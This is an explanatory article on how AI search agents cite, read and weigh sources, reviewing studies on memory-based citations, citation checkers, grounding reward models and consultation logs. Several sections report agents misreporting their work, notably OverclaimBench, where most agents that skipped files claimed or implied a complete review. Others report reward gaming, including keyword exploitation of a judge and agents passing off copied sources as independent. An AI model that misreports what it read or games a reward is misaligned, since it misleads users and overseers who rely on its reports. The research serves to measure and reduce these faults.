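The study tested six open models on 800 questions each, with five Wikipedia passages per question. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, kept the original value in 35 of 426 usable cases, or 8.2 per cent. The table also shows how often the models attached a citation to each kind of claim.

| | Claims from memory | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from the passages |
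|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models cited remembered claims about as readily as other claims, so a reader can't use a citation to tell them apart. Within the Qwen family, the larger models answered from memory more often, perhaps because they have memorized more. These models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues did not test closed frontier models, because their method requires the probability a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), which those models don't expose. It is therefore unknown whether the trend continues in current systems.

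The rates depend on how far the false value is from the original. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6 per cent of cases. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3 per cent. Some answers "from memory" may therefore be sensible rejections of a bad source. For example, a model may read that a politician was elected in 1850 and keep the original date because the one in the passage is implausible.

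In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answers gave both the false value and the one it had learned in training, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these cases as using the passages. An agent that responded this way to a clerk's typing error would be practising source criticism, since it would disclose the conflict and show the resident both prices.

Small oversights can also skew this method's results. At first, the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could take the right year from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and seem to have answered from memory. Changing the titles as well roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

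### Why a support check doesn't find them

By definition, a post-rationalised citation supports its claim, so even a perfect checker of support would miss it.

Abbas and colleagues also ran such a checker, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. On a measure where random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1, the checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than chance.

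They attribute this to the definition, because a model that answers from memory picks a page that agrees with its answer. But that can't explain their result, because the checker read the edited passages. If a model still answered £3 after every passage had been changed to £7, the page it cited contradicted its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 remembered claims, compared with 96.5 per cent of the cited claims taken from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker gave the contradicted claims slightly higher marks, so it was evidently poor at noticing a changed number. The argument from the definition still holds for ordinary, unedited pages. The experiment mainly shows that this kind of checker is weak, and three similar ones did no better.

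### Training on correct answers

Developers often train search agents by rewarding them when the final answer matches a reference answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) examines whether this training also makes the agents' citations more faithful. It compares Qwen2.5-7B with three agents that other researchers had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search.

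Each model answered questions from five passages and ended every sentence with one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from one of the model's sentences, added them to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a *Batman* cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

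The table shows the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the altered passage. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID are sets of questions with passages from Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

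Khan and Bhuyan put the untrained model's rate on the Wikipedia questions at roughly one in seven. The only statistically significant difference between an agent and the original model was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did three points worse. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more, so a large benefit is unlikely, though a small one is possible. This makes sense because the reward depended on the answer, and an agent lost no reward for citing the wrong passage.

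All four models had to read the same passages in this test, and they might cite differently when they search for themselves. The researchers also acknowledge another reading of the results. The altered passage does contain some of the claim's words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to use the passages.

These percentages also don't measure the share of claims that come from memory. A model could take Ledger's name from the right article and then cite the wrong one, making the citation unfaithful even though the claim came from the documents.

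*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) may explain why four words can have this effect. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B the start of an answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is", with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal activations from one run to the other and measured whether a citation or a full stop was then more likely to follow the model's answer.

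The model's decision to cite the document depended heavily on a matching name. The model detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and passed this signal to later layers. Its internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors, though one would expect it to be if the model cited the document because the answer came from there.

The researchers also strengthened the relevant components by 20 per cent. The model then added more than 90 per cent of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers stayed about as accurate. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes, which may run in parallel. However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, and they studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time.

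### What agents report about their own reading

If citations don't show what an agent read, the resident could ask the agent. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how truthfully agents answer such questions. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents review a set of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems or a collection of mathematical proofs for mistakes. The agents are also asked to report how they scoped their review.

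The researchers compared each report with the record of the agent's actions. Their test was lenient: they counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's input. When a review left a file untouched, a judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the report by whether it admitted the gap, did not mention it, or claimed that the agent had read everything. The researchers call the last two kinds of report misleading.

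The twelve models produced 1,140 reviews, 100 each except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced 40 because it refused the three tasks that involved code. In 67.9 per cent of the reviews, the agent left at least one file untouched, and 80.4 per cent of those reviews were misleading.

| | Reviews with a file untouched | Of those: claimed to have read everything | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
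| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
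| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The files fitted within every model's input limit, so the agents could have read them all. Even among the agents that accessed every file, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the text.

The false claims also concealed mistakes. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their users at least knew that the remaining files still needed checking.

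In a separate experiment with six models, telling them to use subagents (helper agents that each do part of the job) produced more complete reviews but didn't solve the problem. When a review was still incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

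The benchmark tests files rather than web pages, so its percentages don't carry over to search agents. A user who asks for a review of 50 files wants the agent to look at all 50, but nobody expects a search agent to open every result. There are also only five tasks, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The benchmark still shows that an agent's account of its own reading is weak evidence when nobody checks it, and this applies to search agents too. The method also carries over, because a program can compare a claim such as "I read the council's minutes" with the log without guessing what the agent intended.

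### A consultation record

A better answer would come with a consultation record, an account of which pages the agent found, opened, relied on and left aside. It serves some of the purpose of an investigator's chain of custody. The resident's record might look like this:

Question: "What does a visitor parking permit cost?", 5 December 2026
Searches: "visitor parking permit price" (10 results); "council minutes visitor permit charge" (10 results)

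| Page | Text the agent received | Opened | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council minutes, November 2025 | Pages 1–14 of 22, including the vote | Yes | Yes |
| City's permit page | Full text | Yes | Yes |
| Local newspaper report | Excerpt, 31 words | No | No |
| Blog post | Excerpt, 24 words | No | No |
| Tourist office's guide | Excerpt, 28 words | No | No |
| 15 other pages | Titles only | No | No |

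According to its own explanation, the agent relied on the minutes because the council sets the charge, and it left aside the price on the city's page because that price predates the vote.

The resident can see from this record that the agent read the vote and didn't overlook the city's page. She can also see that it never opened the blog post, so it can't tell her whether the blogger had bought a permit. Neither search looked for a decision after November 2025, so the agent may have missed another price change. She couldn't have seen either gap from an ordinary list of two links.

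Software should produce everything except the explanation directly from the log, because an account the agent writes from memory may be false, as OverclaimBench shows, and will probably be incomplete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that a report mentioned, on average, only 9.4 per cent of the logged actions. The omissions are understandable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A full list of actions would be unreadable, but a program can condense the log into one row per page without leaving any page out.

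According to OpenAI's documentation, its web search tool logs searches, page openings and searches within a page as separate entries, and lists the cited addresses separately. A program could compare the log with the cited addresses and mark every cited page that the agent never opened.

OpenAI warns that a search entry in the log usually, but not always, includes the query. Opened pages can also appear inside the results of other actions. Singha Roy and colleagues found that counting only the entries for opening a page or searching within it would have missed about three-quarters of the pages that Luna and Sol opened. The software therefore has to save the text that each tool returned as well as the list of actions, including those of any subagents.

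An outsider can't always build such a record. Anthropic encrypts its search results, so for pages the agent didn't open, an outsider would have to list the text received as "unknown" rather than guess that it was "not read". Gemini Deep Research returns only the finished report and its links, so Google would have to supply the record.

Most people won't want to study a table about a £3 permit, so the record can be hidden by default. The resident can open it if she doubts the price or has to contest a fine.

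### Does access show reliance?

A sceptic could object that a log shows only what reached the model, not which sources it used in its answer. The agent may open the minutes, read the vote, and still write the price from memory, and the log would look the same.

The objection is correct, but a log is much more informative about pages the agent did not read. If the text of the minutes never entered the model's input, the agent can't have relied on that text during the session. It may still remember the minutes from training or have read about them elsewhere. Missing text also had a large effect in OverclaimBench, where agents reported a planted defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8 per cent when they hadn't.

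Testing whether an agent relied on its sources requires changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. With saved copies of the pages, a program could replace £3 with £4 and have the agent write its answer again. This takes one extra answer for each fact, so it suits an audit better than everyday use. Abbas and colleagues changed the value in every passage at once, which shows whether the answer came from the documents or from memory, but not which document it came from. If five pages have copied the same price from one another, removing one may not change the answer, because the agent can still take the price from the other four.

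Detecting reliance from a single answer would take less computation. The best signal Abbas and colleagues found compares the model's confidence in the disputed value with and without the passages. It scored 0.79 on average, well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, but it mostly measures whether the model could already produce the value without them. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 claims, yet its answers still followed the edited passages for 191 of those claims.

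Whether a warning based on this signal would help depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that missing a remembered claim is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound citation. Flagging then pays only if

share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a wrong flag is as bad as a missed claim, more than half of the flags have to be right for flagging to help, and the best share the researchers achieved was 45 per cent. If a missed claim is three times as bad, a quarter is enough. With mistakes weighted that way, flagging reduced their total by 32 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8 per cent for each of the other five models.

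The agent's statement that it "relied on the minutes" therefore has to stay separate from the log rows, under a label such as "agent's own explanation". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a similar limit, which is that a log of actions can seldom directly confirm claims about results, such as "the bug is fixed". The resident can check the explanation against the rows above it. For example, if the agent said it had relied on the blogger's experience, she would see that it had read only 24 words of the post.

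## Teaching an agent the whole procedure

A single list of search results can contain copied, undated and outdated pages. Suppose that on 5 December 2026 the resident asks her agent whether she still needs a permit to burn garden waste. The search returns six pages, and according to five of them, she does.

| Page | Permit for a small fire? | Where the information came from | Date of the information |
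|---|---|---|---|
| Environment agency's page, undated | Yes | The 2022 regulation | After March 2022 |
| Amendment in the official gazette, May 2026 | No, up to one cubic metre a day | The amendment itself | May 2026 |
| Three news pages | Yes | One wire story about the 2022 regulation | March 2022 |
| Gardening blog, edited in November 2026 | Yes | The agency's page | Same as the agency's page |

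### Working through the permit case

The agent starts by grouping the pages by evidence root. The three news pages credit the same wire service and share most of their wording, so a copy detector would link them. The wire reporter described the 2022 regulation, the agency's page summarises it, and the blogger cites the agency. All five pages stating that a permit is required therefore trace to that one regulation, which the sixth page amends.

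Next, the agent dates the information. The agency's page mentions a £20 fee that the regulation introduced in March 2022, so the page is newer than that. It doesn't mention the exemption for small fires, so it is probably from before May 2026. The blogger edited his post last month, but he took the rule from the agency, so his information is as old as the agency's.

The agent then looks for the validity period, because an amendment can appear in the gazette months before it takes effect. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark on the timing of laws, tests this skill separately. One of its tasks is to identify which version of a named law was in force on a given date. In the resident's case, the last clause of the amendment sets the start date as 1 July 2026, so the old rule for small fires applied through 30 June.

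Amendments are often hard to read because they consist of editing instructions, such as "in regulation 4, after 'fire' insert 'of more than one cubic metre'". The agent has to open the 2022 regulation and make the change itself. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Prior and colleagues in which models produced exactly the right text for 50 per cent of single amendments and 21 per cent of chains of amendments. A small wording error may not change the meaning, but an official consolidated text is safer if one exists.

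The agent can now decide, because the gazette publishes the rule itself and no second source is needed to confirm that the rule exists. The agent can also explain the other five pages, which were right until 30 June. It would have failed with simpler methods. If it had counted pages, it would have chosen the permit by five to one, and if it had trusted the newest page, it would have chosen the blog. Preferring official pages wouldn't have helped it choose between the agency and the gazette.

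The resident should get an answer like this:

> You don't need a permit for a small fire. Since 1 July 2026, an amendment in the official gazette has allowed you to burn up to one cubic metre of garden waste a day without one. The environment agency's page still gives the old rule. I haven't checked for later amendments or for your council's own rules on smoke.

The remaining details can go in the consultation record. If the fine for an illegal fire were large, the agent should search the gazette for later amendments before answering.

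### Instructions or rewards

A developer can try to teach this procedure by writing it into the prompt. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes Deep Background, a fact-checking prompt thousands of words long. SIFT is his short routine for checking claims online. AACE, an association for educational computing, explains that a user enters a claim of a sentence or two, types "another round" to make the model review its own fact-check, and can then ask for a table of sources. Caulfield considers Deep Background one of the best fact-checking prompts available, though it can use up a free account's allowance in about two minutes.

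Prompts are easy to write and anyone can read them, but models don't always follow them. Telling models to ignore repetition, for example, usually failed to restore their preference for the more credible source. A developer can instead train the model, which requires a way to score thousands of answers on how well they use their sources.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, which Zhao, Hao and colleagues published in October 2026, proposes such a score. A judging model reads the question, the retrieved pages and the answer with its citations, then applies six layers of tests. It stops at the first failure, and that layer's number becomes the answer's score. An answer that passes every test it reaches gets a 7.

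| Layer | What the answer must do | An answer about the fire that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a retrieved page on the subject | "No permit is needed", with no link |
| 2 | Cite at least two pages that support the main claim | The same, with a link only to the gazette |
| 3 | Draw on at least two evidence roots | "A permit is needed", with links to the three news pages |
| 4 | Notice any conflict between the pages | "A permit is needed", with independent support but no mention of the amendment |
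| 5 | State which source holds which position | "Sources differ on whether a permit is needed" |
| 6 | Weigh the sources by authority and recency | Prefers the blog to the gazette because of its recent edit |

If the pages agree, layer 5 tests whether the conclusion is broader or narrower than the sources support, and the judge skips layer 6. An agent may also pass layer 6 by admitting that it can't settle the conflict, provided it names the missing evidence.

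### An audit of correct answers

Zhao and colleagues, several of whom work at Tencent, applied the tree to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao. All the answers had already passed an automatic correctness check.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several links, one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict not mentioned | 32 | 12.5% |
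| Conflict mentioned but poorly attributed | 16 | 6.3% |
| Conclusion too broad or too narrow | 9 | 3.5% |
| Sources poorly weighed | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed everything | 85 | 33.2% |

A third of these correct answers cited several links that all led back to the same root source. Conflicts caused even more trouble. By the table's figures, 54 answers reached the fourth layer with conflicting sources, but 32 of them ignored the conflict and only five handled it well enough to pass.

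The audit can't show how often the assistant was at fault. If every page it retrieved came from one press release, it had no second independent source to cite, and the best it could do was say so. The questions were mainly in Chinese and came from a single service, so the percentages may not apply to other assistants.

### Building the benchmark and the judge

Ordinary answers are poor material for training a judge because so few of them reach the later layers. The researchers therefore constructed cases for each of the nine paths through the tree. They started with a real question and its retrieved pages, and added pages if the path required something those lacked, such as a conflict. They then had a model rewrite the answer so that it failed or passed at the chosen point.

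Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 1,856 of these cases and placed 1,718 on the intended path. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then judged them independently and had to reproduce every step as well as the final number. Human experts read the surviving cases, removed 332 whose verdicts they disagreed with, and dropped 226 that were too easy. Of the remaining 1,160 cases, 692 had the agreement of both models and 468 had the agreement of only one.

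Constructed cases can contain superficial cues to the right answer. In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, tidy text and length found 90.5 per cent of the added pages with no false alarms. Because these pages often determined the right verdict, a judge could have learned to look for them and ignore what they said about the claim. The researchers matched the format of the added pages to the real ones, after which the rule found none. About 81 per cent of the early answers that failed layer 6 also used emphatic language, so the researchers had them rewritten in a neutral tone to prevent a judge from passing the test by detecting confidence.

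They trained their judge from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 17,477 single-layer examples built from other questions. The judge first learned to imitate explanations by a larger model that had reached the right verdict, and then was rewarded for its own correct verdicts. The table shows the percentage of benchmark cases in which each judge chose exactly the right number from 1 to 7.

| Judge | Parameters | Right number |
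|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4 billion | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, after imitation | 4 billion | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after imitation and rewards | 4 billion | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 117 billion | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 1.6 trillion | 75.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, maximum effort | 320 billion | 86.6% |

More reasoning didn't reliably help the untrained models. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 39.3 to 64.2 per cent but lowered Gemma-4-31B's from 30.1 to 21.9. The trained judge was weakest at spotting conclusions that were too broad or too narrow for sources that agreed. Such conclusions are among the most common faults in long research reports.

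The 83.9 per cent figure probably overstates how well the judge would do on everyday answers, because the experts had removed the cases they disputed. Judges can also do much worse on items that weren't used to tune them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 items used to tune it, but 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54.

### What the training changed

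Zhao and colleagues used their judge to train a second model, Qwen3-8B, to write better-grounded answers. They fixed the question, the search and the retrieved pages, so the model could change only its answer. If the judge gave an answer the number y, the reward was

reward = (y − 1) / 6

Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same tree to score two sets of answers to 512 questions, one from before training and one from after 200 training steps. The mean score rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Answers with no valid citation fell from 186 to 20, and those that passed every check rose from 25 to 50. Answers with several links to a single root rose from 123 to 172, becoming the most common result.

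A rise in the mean can come from any layer. The next table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of answers reaching each layer that failed there.

| Layer | Failed before training | Failed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation present | 36% | 4% |
| 2. Several sources | 13% | 1% |
| 3. Independent roots | 43% | 35% |
| 4. Conflict noticed | 39% | 35% |
| 5. Attribution or scope | 54% | 60% |

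The model learned to cite pages, usually more than one. It improved much less at finding independent sources and noticing conflicts, and not at all at layer 5. If the answers that passed the first layer had scored the same on average as before, the drop in uncited answers alone would have produced about two-thirds of the gain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model, because answers that used to fail early now reach the later layers, and those answers may concern harder questions.

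Some of the early failures were probably formatting failures. When the researchers tested the smaller Qwen3-4B on a similar task, its reasoning included a plan to add citations in 74 of 256 cases, but only eight of those 74 answers contained any. Training such a model to print links to the sources it already tracks is useful, but it doesn't make the model better at evaluating them.

### A good answer with a low score

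The score measures how an answer uses the retrieved pages, not whether the answer is true. The reward did not test correctness, and the researchers claim no improvement in accuracy.

In the permit case, a wrong answer can earn a higher reward than the correct one. The correct answer, that the resident doesn't need a permit, is supported only by the gazette. Read strictly, the second layer would fail it for having a single supporting source, and the reward would be (2 − 1) / 6 = 0.17. If the agent wrongly answered that she needs a permit and linked to the agency's page and the blog, the answer would have two supporting sources and fail only at the third layer, for a reward of 0.33. With an independent newspaper report of the 2022 rule in place of the blog, the wrong answer would reach the fourth layer and earn 0.5.

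The researchers intend the score to be used alongside a correctness check, which would catch wrong answers wherever the right one is known. But the sound answer would still score low because it relies on the one document that settles the question. A better rule would require a second root when the sources report an event, and accept a single source when the question is about that source itself, such as a law, contract or dataset.

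The retrieved pages were fixed, so the agent could raise its score only by changing what it wrote about them. It could not look for a parliamentary report on the amendment.

### Earning the reward without the evidence

Rewarding independent sources could teach an agent to pass off copies as independent. It might write that "separate reports confirm" a rule when all the reports come from one wire story, and a judge that accepted this claim would pass the answer. Zhao and colleagues describe a check for this, called the honest ceiling. If all the support among the retrieved pages comes from one root, no truthful answer can score above 3, so a higher score means that either the judge made a mistake or the agent learned to misrepresent copies. Their judge also lists the roots it found, so a person can inspect them.

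They report no result from this check. After training, 316 of the 512 answers scored 4 or more, up from 161 before, but without the ceilings we can't tell how many of these answers deserved that score. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro for the final scores guards against tricks that work only on the small judge. It protects less against a misleading description of the sources, which could fool both models.

Other researchers have dealt with similar tricks. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards search agents for citing all the documents needed to reach the answer. An agent could maximise that reward by citing everything it retrieved, so the method also penalises irrelevant citations. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the judge favoured certain keywords, and a prompt-optimising program exploited this by putting them in a fixed introduction to every explanation. The explanations scored well although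 the introduction added no meaning.

Each page in Zhao and colleagues' data carries an authority label, which brings another risk. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave models claims with evidence from sources labelled high-trust or low-trust. They then swapped the labels without changing the evidence. In their main test, Qwen3-8B changed 10.5 per cent of its confident verdicts. After reinforcement learning with a reward that did not include source trust, it changed 15.0 per cent. This may be because every claim with a low-trust source in the training data was false.

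Most of the changed verdicts moved to or from "not enough information". These changes may not be errors, because a careful reader might also withhold judgement on learning that a source is unreliable. Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" are harder to defend, and they fell from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent. A prompt instruction that labels should affect confidence but not the verdict made verdicts less stable in 14 of 15 comparisons, though the same prompt also advised caution with low-trust evidence. Training on both versions of each claim lowered the rate from 8.9 to 7.8 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter model and had no detectable effect in the larger one.

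### Rewarding the search as well

EchoSpec, which halved the harm from eight false copies in a small model, trains how the agent searches, which Zhao and colleagues held fixed. Yang and colleagues built several versions of a document collection for each question. They added copies of a false claim to some versions and copies of the true claim, in the same wording, to others, so the agent couldn't tell which claim was true from the style or the number of copies. In other versions, they either rewrote the original passage so that the right answer changed, or deleted it so that the agent should decline to answer.

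The reward depends on whether the agent found the original:

- 1 for the right answer after retrieving the original passage, or for declining when the passage doesn't exist
- 0.25 for the right answer without having retrieved it
- 0 for declining when an answer is available
- −0.1 for a wrong answer

The agent receives a small bonus for retrieving useful pages, whatever it then answers. If it takes the right answer from a copy, it receives a quarter of the reward it would get for finding the original passage.

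The size of the penalty determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. With a penalty of λ and a probability p of being right, answering from the original passage beats declining if

p − (1 − p) × λ > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

For λ = 0.1, the threshold is 9 per cent, so the reward favours answering even when the agent is very probably wrong. A penalty of 1 would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. The small penalty is still better than none. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 47 per cent of questions when the researchers had deleted the evidence. When they trained it with a reward only for matching the reference answer, that share fell to between 3 and 14 per cent within 100 steps.

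The EchoSpec agent declined 37.6 per cent of those questions, but it also declined 27.8 per cent when the original passage was available. General caution would explain most of its refusals, so it showed only a slight ability to recognise missing evidence.

Before receiving any rewards, the agent was trained on successful searches by a larger model, which had been given hints about which articles to look up. Agents trained without this stage, on rewards alone, gave the false answer in 69.4 per cent of the cases they had previously got right, compared with 47.2 per cent for agents trained only on the examples and 28.9 per cent for agents trained on both. Rewards can strengthen only behaviour the agent already shows sometimes, and an untrained agent rarely searches past the copies.

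### Verification in investigators' software

In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found little sign of better tools for professional investigators, even though verification is part of their job. Fourteen studies dealt mainly with collecting material, 12 with analysing it and only six with verifying it. None proposed a complete process that compares sources, tracks where claims came from and detects deliberate deception.

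More than 20 of the studies identified invented claims as a problem, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system made them on material from its own field. That system, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a rate of 4 per cent on a curated collection of documents. The collection is private, so nobody else can repeat the test, and the field has no shared public benchmark. No study preserved copies of the pages it relied on, which is a basic step under the Berkeley Protocol.

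The reviewers chose the studies by hand, and many of the models are old. Of the 74 studies, 14 concern unrelated subjects such as surgery and serve only as background. One of the survey's leading examples is an earlier system by its own first author. The counts are a rough guide to the field, but verification work is too scarce for the choice of studies to explain.

Two of the studies show why knowledge tests are a poor substitute for tests of real work. GPT-4o scored 91 per cent on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72. But in a test based on analysts' real work, which included sorting 488 articles and writing reports, no model met the analysts' standard for identifying who was behind a complex attack.

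Palmieri and colleagues recommend that software collect and sort the material while analysts remain responsible for verifying it. But analysts can't verify a report by reading it closely. In another study that Palmieri and colleagues cite, ten professional threat hunters judged fake intelligence reports to be true about as often as real ones, even though the fakes came from GPT-2, a 2019 model.
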